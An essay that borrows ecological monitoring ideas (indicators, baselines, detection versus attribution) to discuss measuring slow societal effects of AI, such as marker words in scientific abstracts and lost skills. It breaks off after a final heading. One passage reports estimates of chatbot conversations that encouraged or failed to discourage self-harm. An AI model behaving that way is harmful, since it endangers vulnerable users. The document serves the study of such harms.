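# Detecting the slow side effects of AI with the methods of ecological monitoring

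## Slow, diffuse harms and the monitoring that looks for them

Ecological monitoring is the repeated measurement of the same features of a living system, such as the number of birds in a wood or the oxygen in a lake, to find out whether they are changing and why. Ecologists need it because much environmental damage happens without any event that a person could witness. A population can shrink over twenty years while each year looks much like the one before. By the time somebody notices, there are several plausible causes, such as a pesticide, a warmer climate, a new road or a disease. Ecologists have developed methods for this situation, and over the past decade or so they have relied more on automatic recorders and on software that identifies species.

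Artificial intelligence (AI) may have effects of the same kind. A slow side effect of AI is an unintended change, caused by the use of AI systems, that is small per person or per use, builds up over months or years, and produces no single incident. After an incident such as a self-driving car hitting a cyclist, an investigator can work backwards from the date, the place, the injured person and the vehicle. With a slow side effect, nobody can name the day it began, no one person is affected enough to complain, and other events from the same period could explain the change just as well.

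AI could cause several slow, diffuse harms. People who write with chatbots, or read a lot of their output, may adopt their vocabulary, making public language more uniform. People who hand a task to an AI system may lose the ability to do it unaided, or never acquire it. Employers may hire fewer beginners because AI does the work that beginners used to learn on, which would leave them short of experienced staff ten years later. People who take their worries to a chatbot every evening may come to depend on it for reassurance they once got from friends.

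All of these are hypotheses. The definition contains a causal claim, so a candidate qualifies only once somebody has shown that the change is real and that AI use caused it. Whether the change is harmful is a separate question, since some changes may be good, such as feeling less lonely after a week with a chatbot.

### Why such effects are hard to see

The literary scholar Rob Nixon coined the phrase "slow violence" in 2011 for harm so gradual, delayed and dispersed that people fail to recognise it as harm. *Environmental Slow AI* (2026) applies the idea to the electricity, water and waste behind generative AI, where the consequences of a user's prompt appear in other places and other decades. The cause of these harms is at least known, whereas the cause of changes in people's language, skill or dependence is also in doubt.

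Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a user who keeps asking an assistant whether some quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time will find nothing wrong, but over many sessions they may harden the user's view. A gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgement doesn't leave a text that anyone can copy and inspect, as a dangerous answer does. The cause is also hard to establish. If a user becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, the user may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. Measuring such harms also means choosing an outcome, a period, a comparison and how large a change matters, which a test of single answers can skip. An average can also hide a group that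 is doing badly.

Li and colleagues call the result trajectory neglect, the underestimation of harms that depend on a history of use. Their position paper has no measurements of its own, and they present the quarrelling user as an illustration. Still, the mistake they warn against is real, because a developer who finds no unacceptable reply in a sample of outputs has learned very little about how a year of use affects people.

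In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) screened 1,781 documents, kept 86, and concluded that large-scale risks from AI rarely have a single source and tend to be cumulative rather than sudden. They deliberately did not judge whether the risks other academics had described were plausible, so their review shows that many researchers expect slow harm, but not that anyone has found it.

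### From a microphone to a trend

Ecologists have had to check for slow changes that they only suspected. *Perspectives in machine learning for wildlife conservation* (Tuia, Kellenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers around Ithaca, New York, followed the Carolina wren, a songbird, after the harsh winter of 2015. Microphones had recorded more than 35,000 hours of sound, or about four years of continuous listening. A program called BirdNET picked out the wren's calls, which let the researchers document the population's gradual recovery.

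Automated monitoring begins with a recording device, and *Towards the fully automated monitoring of ecological communities* (Besson, Alison and colleagues, 2022) reviews the available kinds. Microphones on trees and hydrophones under water pick up animals that call, even in darkness or fog, but are of little use for silent ones. A camera trap has a low-power infrared sensor that switches the camera on when an animal passes, and more than a million are in use around the world. Environmental DNA, or eDNA, is the genetic material that organisms shed into water, soil and air through skin, mucus and faeces. Automatic samplers can now collect, copy and store it without a human present, though in 2022 a laboratory still had to sequence it. Satellites cover far more ground, and their images are now sharp enough to count large animals as well as track changes in habitat. Each of these devices misses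 something, so some projects combine several at one site.

A time-lapse camera on lithium batteries can run for months, but somebody has to walk out and change the memory card. A recorder with a network connection can send its data to a server, but it needs antennas and a power supply in the middle of a habitat. Continuous sound recordings often exceed a terabyte, so some devices do a first analysis on site and keep only the stretches that contain something of interest.

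Next, a program called a classifier assigns each sound or image to a category, such as a species. It is usually a neural network trained on examples that people have labelled. Without a classifier, unlabelled material accumulates. In August 2021 the platform Agouti held 31 million camera-trap images, of which people had labelled 1.5 million. Classifiers make more mistakes at sites unlike those in their training data.

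The output is a list of detections with times and places, from which the number of birds still has to be estimated. A week with few detections may be due to fewer wrens, wind or a dead battery. Ecologists therefore use a statistical model that accounts for detection probability, the chance that the monitoring records something that is present. The model estimates how many animals there are, or how much of an area they occupy, with a margin of error. Researchers publish the trend in these estimates over the years, and a conservation agency can act on it.

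Besson and colleagues acknowledge that most projects have automated only some of these links, and that even the automated parts need a great deal of human labelling and maintenance.

The wren example also illustrates four terms used in monitoring. The recorded calls are an *indicator*, something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure, here the size of the population. The abundance of wrens before the bad winter is the *baseline*, the state against which researchers measure change. Without it, nobody could call the later rise a recovery. *Detection* of a trend means establishing that the numbers have changed by more than their usual year-to-year variation. *Attribution* means establishing how far a particular cause is responsible for the change. The microphones around Ithaca could show that wrens became scarce and then common again, but attributing the decline to the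 winter requires further evidence, such as evidence that wrens in milder places did not decline in the same year. People who argue about AI often confuse detection with attribution, and assume that chatbots caused a change because it followed their arrival.

### How people watch deployed AI today

The best-known public records of harm from AI are incident databases. Volunteers and researchers have built the AI Incident Database mostly from news reports. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm "to people, property, or the environment where an AI system is implicated", and by October 2025 it contained 1,200 incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor that also draws on news reports.

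Such a database works best for crashes. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Even with identifiable victims, the editors could not determine when the algorithm had entered the process, or when the harm ended, since some children had gone into foster care. They also had to decide whether to count the scandal as one incident or one per family.

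News-based counts can follow reality poorly even when the events are discrete. California allows a check because the state requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared those reports with the news-based AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database showed at most four incidents a month, while the state registered up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and shifting one series by up to six months in either direction did not produce a significant match. They also used each source separately to assign every month a phase, such as "rapid expansion". The two sets of labels agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

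These figures need some caution. The paper counts 85 months in a period that has 74. Part of the mismatch between press coverage and crashes may also exist because the database includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. Still, car crashes are among the easiest harms to report. If press coverage follows them this loosely, it will reveal little of any decline in unaided skill.

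Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count of incidents can rise because systems become more harmful per use, because more people use them, or because journalists take more interest, and that the total alone does not show which. News-based databases also over-represent dramatic events reported in English relative to chronic and diffuse ones.

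Their worked example concerns conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them. After they removed duplicates and general articles, the OECD monitor yielded one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. They then extended figures that OpenAI had published about its own users to other chatbots, and estimated that there were 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Total conversations on the subject grew from about 4 million to about 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from roughly 60% to a third even though the number that went badly rose.

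The estimate of millions is probably too high, because OpenAI measured its failure rates on deliberately challenging conversations. Even if it were a hundred times too high, it would still far exceed the number of cases in the database. The two sources count different things, because the press mostly hears of a conversation when someone has come to physical harm.

Legal reporting duties do not fill the gap, because each applies only after an event, and a slow side effect would trigger none of them. The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to report serious incidents to the authorities, who have no mandate to publish the reports. California's 2025 law, and New York's from 2027, cover a few developers and a short list of catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. As of May 2026, Mengesha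 and colleagues had found no other jurisdiction that required or even encouraged AI incident reports.

### The official survey of the field

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a broad survey of the subject under the number AI 800-4. To write it, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with federal staff, one with invited outside experts and one with 157 members of a larger consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the results into six categories of monitoring:

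- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service stays up
- human factors: how people and the system interact
- security: whether it resists attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it keeps to laws and rules
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes "human flourishing"

The last category, "large-scale impacts", covers properties of the AI system that have wide consequences, rather than the consequences themselves. To keep the task tractable, Rao and colleagues consider only the system and the components it directly interacts with. They expressly leave out societal indicators, broader economic trends and the spread of AI models. That is a defensible choice for a standards agency with a finite budget, but monitoring within this scope could miss slow side effects that appear outside the system.

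Workshop participants repeatedly questioned this boundary. One asked how to document the ways that using these systems changes users' behaviour. Another complained that current efforts focus on incidents, which depend on news coverage, and someone asked how to approach long-term monitoring instead. The survey lists, among other gaps, that incident logs do not capture large-scale impacts, particularly harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any one of them.

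That phrase comes from Paeth and colleagues, who posed it as a question about their own database. Their answer was less pessimistic than the NIST summary suggests. The editors include such cases, for example when a recommendation algorithm amplifies misinformation, but find them the hardest to analyse and compare. A single entry can record that somebody alleges a harm to society, but it cannot show the harm growing from year to year.

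### Joining use to impact

An earlier proposal comes closer to what an ecologist would ask for. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments gather and connect three kinds of information: where and in which industries companies have built AI models into products, what people do with those products, and how this affects people and society. The third kind includes incidents but also survey answers, employment rates and income gaps.

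They list figures that a government could request, and give a use, a drawback and a precedent for each. The volume of AI use by industry might show that a critical sector depends on a single supplier. The volume by region could be compared with regional economic results. The precedents they cite include the UK's Office for National Statistics, which already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and the US Food and Drug Administration, which tracks the effects of medicines across whole populations after approval.

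Like an ecological monitoring programme, this proposal measures both the suspected cause and the suspected effect, in the same places over the same period. An incident database has neither measure in usable form. But Stein and colleagues are too quick to say that causal connections can be inferred from the combined data. Clerical hiring might fall fastest in the regions that use the most AI, but those regions may also be richer, have younger populations and have more offices, and any of these differences could affect hiring. Linked data let researchers attempt attribution, but they still have to design the comparison.

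Stein and Dunlop (2024) themselves warn in *Safe beyond sale* that a government that scans its citizens' chats with AI limits their political freedom. Companies also regard much of the data as commercially sensitive. The proposal has made little progress; in 2026 Rao and colleagues still listed information sharing as immature.

### Forecasts before, measurements after

AI governance has borrowed from environmental practice before, but it took impact assessment rather than monitoring. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) draws lessons for AI from the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires developers of many large projects to assess the environmental impact before they receive a permit. Algorithmic impact assessments follow that model. In Canada, officials who plan to use an automated decision system fill in a questionnaire about its likely effects.

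An impact statement is a forecast of the probable effects of a project such as a dam or a road, which an authority weighs before deciding whether to allow construction. Monitoring starts from measurements and continues after the project opens, and it can detect an effect that no one predicted, provided that the effect changes something people are measuring.

The forecasts have a mixed record. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions that developers had made for 28 British projects. They could check only 488 (56%). Of those, 383 were accurate or nearly so, which is 79% of the predictions they could check and 44% of the total. According to Dipper (1998), such audits were not widespread, so the accuracy of most projects' predictions was unknown.

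Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, argue that AI documentation has inherited the weakness of environmental impact statements. They say American officials judged impacts piecemeal, and the statements came to serve as justifications for projects. They see the same danger in model cards, the short documents in which developers report how a model performed in tests at one moment, and they want developers to keep updating the record as people use the system. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, takes more from environmental law and calls for both mandatory impact assessments and public monitoring that gathers independent information about AI's effects on society.

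For slow side effects, the forecast is the weaker of the two. A dam stays in place and unchanged, but a chatbot's developer may replace the underlying model several times in the years a slow effect would take to build up. A developer can also truthfully write that an assistant "may affect users' independent judgement". That prediction has no indicator, baseline or date, so nobody could check it, just as the auditors could not check 377 of the British predictions.

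## Choosing what to measure: indicator species and indicator words

Nobody can record everything that lives in a forest, so the designers of a monitoring programme first decide what to count. They often choose an indicator, as the researchers around Ithaca did when they used recorded calls to follow the wrens. Landres, Verner and Thomas (1988), in *Ecological Uses of Vertebrate Indicator Species*, use the term indicator species for an organism whose presence, numbers or breeding success is used to judge conditions that are hard to measure directly. Certain lichens, for example, disappear where sulphur dioxide pollutes the air, so a botanist who finds none on trees where they ought to grow has some evidence of pollution without sampling the air.

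An indicator can show that something is wrong, and sometimes it can also help to identify the cause. Niemi and McDonald (2004), in *Application of Ecological Indicators*, use the peregrine falcon as an example of both. The collapse of its population in the 1950s alerted biologists to a problem, and research traced the collapse to DDT and related pesticides, which thin eggshells. The worldwide decline of frogs and other amphibians also alerted biologists to a problem, but research found no single cause. Habitat change, climate, chemicals, disease, invasive species and the wildlife trade probably all contribute.

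### Exposure is not effect

An exposure indicator, such as pesticide residue in a falcon's body, shows that the suspected cause is present. An effect indicator, such as the thickness of the falcon's eggshells, shows that something of value has changed.

The US Environmental Protection Agency built this distinction into its plans for a national monitoring programme. In *Ecological Indicators for Regional Monitoring* (Hunsaker, Carpenter and Messer, 1990), exposure indicators measure an ecosystem's contact with poisons, nutrients, heat or acidity. "Response indicators", the paper's term for effect indicators, measure the state of the ecosystem's organisms and communities. The agency planned to judge an ecosystem's condition by the response indicators and then look for associations with exposure, but it did not promise to establish cause and effect.

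Monitoring needed to measure both exposure and effect because exposure is a poor guide to effect. Animals that take in too much metal produce more metallothioneins, proteins that bind it. Measuring these proteins detects exposure very well, but Niemi and McDonald point out that nobody knows whether a high reading means anything for the species' condition or numbers. At a US training workshop, Yoder (2003), in *Introduction to Environmental Indicators of Riverine Ecosystem Quality*, said the national problem in the field was that exposure indicators were being misused as response indicators. In Ohio, chemical and biological assessments of the same rivers often disagreed about whether a river was in good condition.

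People make the same mistake with AI, where exposure is much easier to count than effects. The number of people who use a chatbot, the hours they spend with it and the share of essays it helped to write are all exposure indicators. A steep rise in any of them could accompany great harm, no harm or a benefit.

### What makes a good indicator

*Challenges in the development and use of ecological indicators* (Dale and Beyeler, 2001) lists eight criteria for choosing an indicator. An indicator should, among other things, be sensitive to the stress in question, be easy to measure, and respond early enough to leave time for action. Miners' canaries met these three criteria, since a canary visibly collapsed at gas concentrations that were not yet dangerous to people.

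A sensitive indicator is of little use unless it is also *specific*, meaning that few causes other than the suspected one can change it. The gopher tortoise is very sensitive to disturbed soil, so its absence from a suitable site suggests that somebody has disturbed the ground there. That inference holds only where people do not catch tortoises for food or pump gas into their burrows to drive out snakes. Landres and colleagues describe a draft plan for a US National Forest that proposed the raccoon as an indicator of riverbank habitat. Raccoons do well on human rubbish and live in many kinds of place, so a healthy number of them would have been very weak evidence about the state of the riverbank.

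An indicator must also be steady when nothing is wrong. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, people collected more than 30,000 oiled bird carcasses. But seabird populations vary so much even without a spill that researchers had trouble distinguishing the trends in oiled areas from those elsewhere. Niemi and McDonald note that sensitivity and steadiness conflict, because an indicator that reacts readily to a stress tends to react to other things too.

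An otherwise good indicator can cost too much to monitor. Landres and colleagues cite a calculation for the pileated woodpecker, a bird of old forests. Detecting a 10% year-to-year change in its numbers with 95% confidence would have cost more than a million dollars a year.

The last requirement is an understood mechanism. Tree swallows feed their nestlings flying insects that spent their early lives in the water, so contaminants pass from the sediment to the insects and then to the chicks. A biologist who finds a chemical in a nestling therefore knows roughly where it came from. The North American Breeding Bird Survey covers a far larger area and had been running for 38 years when Niemi and McDonald wrote. It shows trends over large regions well, but explanations of those trends remain speculative because the survey has no comparable mechanism linking its bird counts to a cause.

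### Scoring an indicator

Ecologists usually measure how well a species marks out a particular kind of site with the indicator value of Dufrêne and Legendre (1997), from *Species assemblages and indicator species*. It is the product of two proportions, specificity and fidelity. *Specificity*, which has a narrower meaning here than above, is the species' average abundance in one group of sites divided by the sum of its averages in all the groups. *Fidelity* is the share of sites in that group where the species occurs.

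Indicator value = specificity × fidelity × 100

Suppose an ecologist compares ten ungrazed plots of grassland with ten grazed ones. A certain plant covers on average 8% of the ground in the ungrazed plots and 2% in the grazed plots, so its specificity for ungrazed land is 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8. It grows in nine of the ten ungrazed plots, so its fidelity is 0.9. Its indicator value is 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72. A plant would score the maximum of 100 if it grew in every ungrazed plot and in no grazed one. A plant that grew only on ungrazed land but in just one of the ten plots would score 10, because an ecologist would probably not find it in a new ungrazed plot.

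Dufrêne and Legendre suggested treating a value above 25 as strong, but a plant can score higher without indicating anything about grazing. With two groups, a plant spread evenly over every plot has a specificity of 0.5 and a fidelity of 1, so it scores 50. The method therefore includes a permutation test, in which a computer shuffles the labels "grazed" and "ungrazed" among the plots many times, recalculates the score each time, and counts how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the real one. The evenly spread plant fails because shuffling doesn't change its score. Bakker's textbook chapter *ISA* applies the method to oak stands with different grazing histories, where only six of the 103 plant species passed the test.

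The calculation requires the ecologist to know beforehand which plots animals have grazed. Nobody has an equivalent record for texts that people may or may not have written with AI.

### One species rarely represents the others

Landres and colleagues objected on more basic grounds to US agencies' use of a few vertebrate species to judge how many others were doing. The agencies assumed that species with similar needs increase and decline together. One proposal would have managed 414 species of forest vertebrates by looking after elk and three kinds of hawk.

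Evidence from Oregon contradicted the assumption. Researchers compared the density of 19 bird species in managed forest and in undisturbed old forest. The birds belonged to five guilds, groups of species that use the same resources in similar ways. In four guilds the species did not change in parallel, and some increased where others decreased. The species changed together only in the fifth guild, which had two members. Landres and colleagues explain that two birds may eat the same insects and still differ in where they nest, what preys on them and where they spend the winter, any of which can limit their numbers. They conclude that ecologists should use indicators only when direct measurement is impossible, and should test each one in the area where they intend to use it.

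Sixteen years later, Niemi and McDonald wrote that ecologists had heavily criticised virtually all attempts to use indicators, and that many of the criticisms were well deserved. Ecologists have responded by using sets of indicators. Dale and Beyeler want the set to cover several levels, from single organisms to whole landscapes, so that no one species has to represent the rest. The index of biotic integrity, which James Karr introduced in 1981, combines 12 measures of the fish in a stream, such as the number of species and the proportion of predators, and compares them with those from an undisturbed stream in the same region. Quite different sets of readings can add up to the same total, so a careful programme publishes the components along with the index.

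A set of indicators helps only if researchers have tested the link between each one and the condition it is meant to indicate. Ten untested indicators may all be wrong in the same direction. Landres and colleagues recommend treating an indicator like any other statistical estimate and measuring its accuracy.

### Marker words in 15 million abstracts

The best-developed exposure indicator for AI is vocabulary. Language models use some words, called marker words, much more often than people did before such models were available. The most famous is "delve". In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) searched for marker words in 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers.

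Kobak and colleagues could not tell which of the abstracts had been written with AI assistance, so they borrowed an idea from epidemiology. During the Covid pandemic, statisticians estimated how many people would have died in a normal year and subtracted that figure from the actual deaths. Kobak and colleagues likewise estimated how often each word would normally have appeared and subtracted that from its actual frequency.

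For each word they calculated *p*, the share of a year's abstracts that contain it at least once. They then estimated *q*, the share they would have expected in 2024 without language models, by extending the trend from 2021 to 2022 for another two years:

q = p(2022) + 2 × [p(2022) − p(2021)]

If a word had become rarer between 2021 and 2022, they set the bracket to zero, so *q* never fell below the 2022 level. This makes the estimate of excess use more cautious. They did not use 2023, because ChatGPT, released in November 2022, might already have affected that year's abstracts.

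If a hypothetical word appears in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.2% in 2022, its expected share for 2024, *q*, is 1.6%. If its actual share that year, *p*, is 4.8%, the excess gap, *p* − *q*, is 3.2 percentage points, and the excess ratio, *p*/*q*, is 3.

Kobak and colleagues use both measures because each suits a different kind of word. The ratio identifies rare words such as "delves", which appeared 28.0 times as often as expected, "underscores" (13.8 times) and "showcasing" (10.7 times). A word as common as "potential" could not have reached a ratio of 28, but the gap shows its increase. The share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points higher than the trend predicted (a gap of 0.052).

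Vocabulary changes every year, so they repeated the analysis for each year from 2013. Earlier surges came from events, with "ebola" reaching a ratio of 9.9 in 2015 and "zika" 40.4 in 2017. But no word had a gap above 0.01 from 2013 to 2019, and the first to exceed it were words like "pandemic" and "lockdown". By their thresholds, they counted 190 excess words in 2021 and 454 in 2024.

The two surges differ in kind as well as size. Kobak and colleagues classified the words without knowing which year each came from. The pandemic words were almost all about subject matter, whereas 379 of the 2024 words were matters of style, and two thirds of those were verbs. This supports the specificity of the indicator, because a new disease can explain a rise in "remdesivir", but it is hard to think of a discovery that would make researchers across biomedicine use "notably" more often.

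### From single words to a minimum

If language models account for every extra abstract containing "potential", then authors used them on at least 5.2% of abstracts. Many abstracts written with a model's help don't contain that word, so Kobak and colleagues compared the observed and expected shares of abstracts containing at least one word from a group. The gap was 13.6 percentage points for a group of 291 rarer words and 13.4 for a separate group of ten common words (across, additionally, comprehensive, crucial, enhancing, exhibited, insights, notably, particularly, within). They averaged the two gaps and concluded that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts, or about 200,000 papers a year.

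In indicator value terms, "delves" has high specificity but very low fidelity, because few model-assisted abstracts contain it. Looking for any word in a group raises fidelity, much as a botanist who looks for any of a dozen lichens will find one at more sites than a botanist who looks for a single kind.

The 13.5% is a lower bound because it leaves out two kinds of assisted abstract. Some contain none of the listed words. Others contain a listed word, such as "across", that the author would have used anyway, so the calculation counts them in the expected share.

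The estimate of AI use could also be too high, because a researcher who reads "crucial" every day may start to write it without any help from a machine. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate such borrowing from direct use. They expect borrowing to be much smaller and slower, which is plausible for 2024, only two years after ChatGPT appeared, but this assumption becomes less safe with every year that people read model output. Borrowing is also one of the slow side effects that a monitor would want to find, so in later years the count will mix an exposure (direct use) with an effect (borrowing).

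Comparisons between groups also need care, because some groups' use may be easier to detect. The lower bound was about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Researchers writing in a second language may well use these tools more. But native speakers may also be quicker to notice and delete unnatural words, so they could use models just as often and leave fewer traces. Ecologists would call this a difference in detection probability. Kobak and colleagues suspect that actual use is closer to their highest bounds, which exceed 30%, because those may come from the researchers who edit least.

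None of this shows harm. An abstract that contains "crucial" may be clearer than the one its author would have written alone, and a Korean cardiologist may have saved a week of struggling with English. Kobak and colleagues discuss the danger that model-assisted writing becomes less diverse and carries false statements into the literature, but they did not measure either. Their figure measures exposure to the models, as pesticide residue measures exposure to a pesticide, rather than an effect such as eggshell thinning.

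### A second method as a check

A second estimate from a different method is more useful than another word list of the same kind. Kobak and colleagues did not use reference groups, but Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built them in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*. They took paragraphs written before ChatGPT, had a model reduce each to an outline, and had it write a new paragraph from that outline. This gave them human and machine versions of almost the same content.

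They counted how often each word occurs in the two versions, and treated the sentences of any later month as a mixture, with a share α from the machine and the rest from people. They estimated α as the value that makes the observed words most probable. When they tested the method on mixtures of known composition, the error stayed below 3.5 percentage points.

Liang and colleagues estimated from 1.1 million papers that language models had substantially modified 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts by September 2024. The figure was 7.7% for mathematics and 8.9% for 15 journals of the Nature group. The method gave 2.4% for computer science in November 2022, when almost none of the text could have come from ChatGPT, so that figure measures its false alarms.

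These are percentages of sentences, while those of Kobak and colleagues are of whole abstracts, so the two need not match. Liang and colleagues have to guess which model authors use and how they instruct it, and they caution that they detect statistical patterns and do not measure use directly. Kobak and colleagues make no such guess but depend on a straight line drawn through two years. Despite these different weaknesses, both methods found a sharp rise after ChatGPT, and a larger one in computing than elsewhere, so the exposure itself is hard to doubt. Asking authors would not have revealed it, since only two of the 200 computer science papers from February 2024 that Liang and colleagues read disclosed that a model had helped with the writing.

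### How an indicator wears out

In March and April 2024, several research groups published lists of words that ChatGPT overused. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked those words monthly in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2018 and 2024. "Delve" and "intricate" rose steeply through 2023 and fell from April 2024. "Significant" and "additionally", which models also favour, kept rising, while "is" and "are", which models use less than people do, kept declining.

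Authors probably kept using models but removed the words that might give them away. If they had stopped using models, all the marker words should have moved back towards their old levels. Authors also had a motive to remove them, since by then peer reviewers were treating "delve" as a sign that the author might not be a native speaker of English.

Another group of researchers attributed the decline of "delve" to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and which may have written differently. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline began before that release could have had an effect. Their timing argument holds for the start of the decline, but it does not show how much of the later decline came from authors and how much from new models. Both probably contributed. It is also unclear why "significant" survived. Fewer people had read the paper that identified it, but the word is also too ordinary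 to arouse suspicion.

A word is easy to avoid. Geng and Trotta had a model revise abstracts, once with a plain request and once with an instruction not to use "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" and "showcasing". The instruction made those words less frequent but did not eliminate them.

Authors and model developers read papers about marker words and change their behaviour in response, which indicator species such as lichens cannot do. This is a case of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for purposes of control. Ecology has a version of this problem, because land managers know which species count. Landres and colleagues object to elk as an indicator because hunters and wildlife managers adjust elk numbers directly, which makes the numbers a poor guide to the state of the forest. But the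 elk still respond to their habitat as before, and an ecologist can look for a species that nobody manages.

When an indicator weakens, it can fall even as the thing it tracks rises. Suppose assisted papers once contained an average of three more marker words than unassisted ones, but after some years of careful editing contain only one more. If the share of assisted papers has meanwhile doubled from 20% to 40%, the excess averaged over all papers has dropped from 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 words per paper to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Anyone who watched only the word count would report a decline in the use of AI.

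### Keeping the indicator in repair

Some of the remedies follow from the ecologists' experience. A monitor should track many words. Geng and Trotta advise including common ones, because authors are less likely to notice and delete them. The monitor should also include words that models avoid, such as "is", because an author who has learned to delete "delve" will seldom think to put "is" back in. Very common words are of little use for judging a single short text, but they work well across hundreds of thousands of texts.

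One remedy with no counterpart in the study of lichens is to keep part of the list unpublished. A research group could divide its marker words at random, publish one half and hold back the other. If use of the published words then fell while use of the hidden words kept rising, the group would have good evidence that authors were avoiding known words rather than giving up AI. If use of both halves fell together, a new model that uses different words would be a more likely explanation. Secrecy makes it harder for others to check the work, so the group could deposit the hidden words with a journal or archive and release them when it stops using them.

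Researchers also need to remeasure regularly how strongly each word on the list is tied to AI use. The data in all three of these word studies end in 2024, and developers have since replaced the models whose word use the lists describe. Researchers can easily update the lists with Liang and colleagues' procedure, by having each new model rewrite old human paragraphs and counting the words again. But that leaves out the editing people do afterwards, which causes much of the weakening in the link between the words and AI use. To capture it, researchers would need a panel of authors willing to record when they use a model and share the finished texts.

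### What would an effect indicator look like?

Similarity between texts could be used to test the suspicion that AI makes public language more uniform. Liang and colleagues represented the content of computer science abstracts as lists of numbers, with similar abstracts close together, and measured the distance from each abstract to its nearest neighbour. In September 2024, the half of the papers with closer neighbours had more AI-modified sentences, an estimated 23.0% against 18.7%. Models may have made these papers alike, or researchers in crowded fields, whose papers were already alike, may have used models more because they were in a hurry. Liang and colleagues found some evidence for the first explanation. Papers with high and low AI use were about equally close to the papers of 2022, but differed more in how close they were to other papers of 2023.

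To turn this into a yearly indicator, a monitor would have to compare samples of equal size. The number of papers posted each month more than doubled between early 2018 and late 2024, and in a larger set the nearest neighbour is closer by chance alone. The monitor would also have to decide what is worth protecting. Uniform phrasing may do no damage in an abstract, where readers mostly want to find the result, but it would be a loss if researchers asked a narrower range of questions. Detecting that would require comparing topics and methods separately from wording. To learn whether people's own language has changed, the monitor would need language they produced without a model, such as handwritten exams or unscripted conversation.

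The loss of unaided skill needs a different kind of measurement, because ordinary work no longer reveals it. A programmer with a good assistant may deliver better code every year while becoming worse at finding a fault alone. The obvious effect indicator is a yearly test in which comparable programmers look for errors in short programs without AI. A second test, of a skill they rarely delegate to AI, would make the indicator more specific. If both scores fell, a change in who takes the tests would be a better explanation than AI. The time people need might change before the number of correct answers does. Such a test would be expensive, since every reading takes an hour of somebody's time, and it would become less reliable, like the word lists, if the questions leaked or an employer tied promotion to the score. A programme that began in 2026 would also be testing people who had already had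 access to chatbots for four years.

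## Establishing what was normal before

Treating the skills of people who already use chatbots as normal would repeat a mistake from fisheries science. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly pointed out that experts tended to judge a fish stock against its size at the start of their own careers, when it had often already shrunk a great deal. The next generation started from an even lower level. If a stock falls from 100 to 60 during one career and from 60 to 36 during the next, each generation sees a loss of 40%, but the stock has lost 64% overall. Pauly called this error of taking an already altered state as normal, because nobody measured or remembers the earlier one, the shifting baseline syndrome.

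The error can affect official targets. In 2012 a British conservation agency set restoration goals for the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea, using data from the previous ten years. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* points out that this choice ignored two centuries of loss.

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviews 73 studies of what people of different ages or experience regarded as normal, or had noticed changing. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures that showed a clear direction. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest did. Some of this difference may be nostalgia, since most of the studies had no historical record to check people's memories against. Journals may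 also have rejected studies that found no difference. Every study questioned people at a single point in time, so none tracked how a population's idea of normal changed.

*Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) compared what people in the UK believed about ten garden birds with more than 50 years of survey counts. According to *Shifting baseline syndrome*, a summary by the British environmental education association NAEE, younger and less experienced people knew less about the declines and were less likely to see a need to help species such as the house sparrow. But *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?* (Jones, Turvey and Papworth, 2021) put similar questions to people who run nature reserves and found that experience made no significant difference to the bird numbers they reported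 or aimed for. Perhaps managers who have written counts to consult don't need to rely on memory.

Nobody has shown that the same thing happens with AI, but it easily could. A teacher who started work in 2024 has only ever marked homework essays that a chatbot could have written.

### Recovering a baseline that nobody recorded

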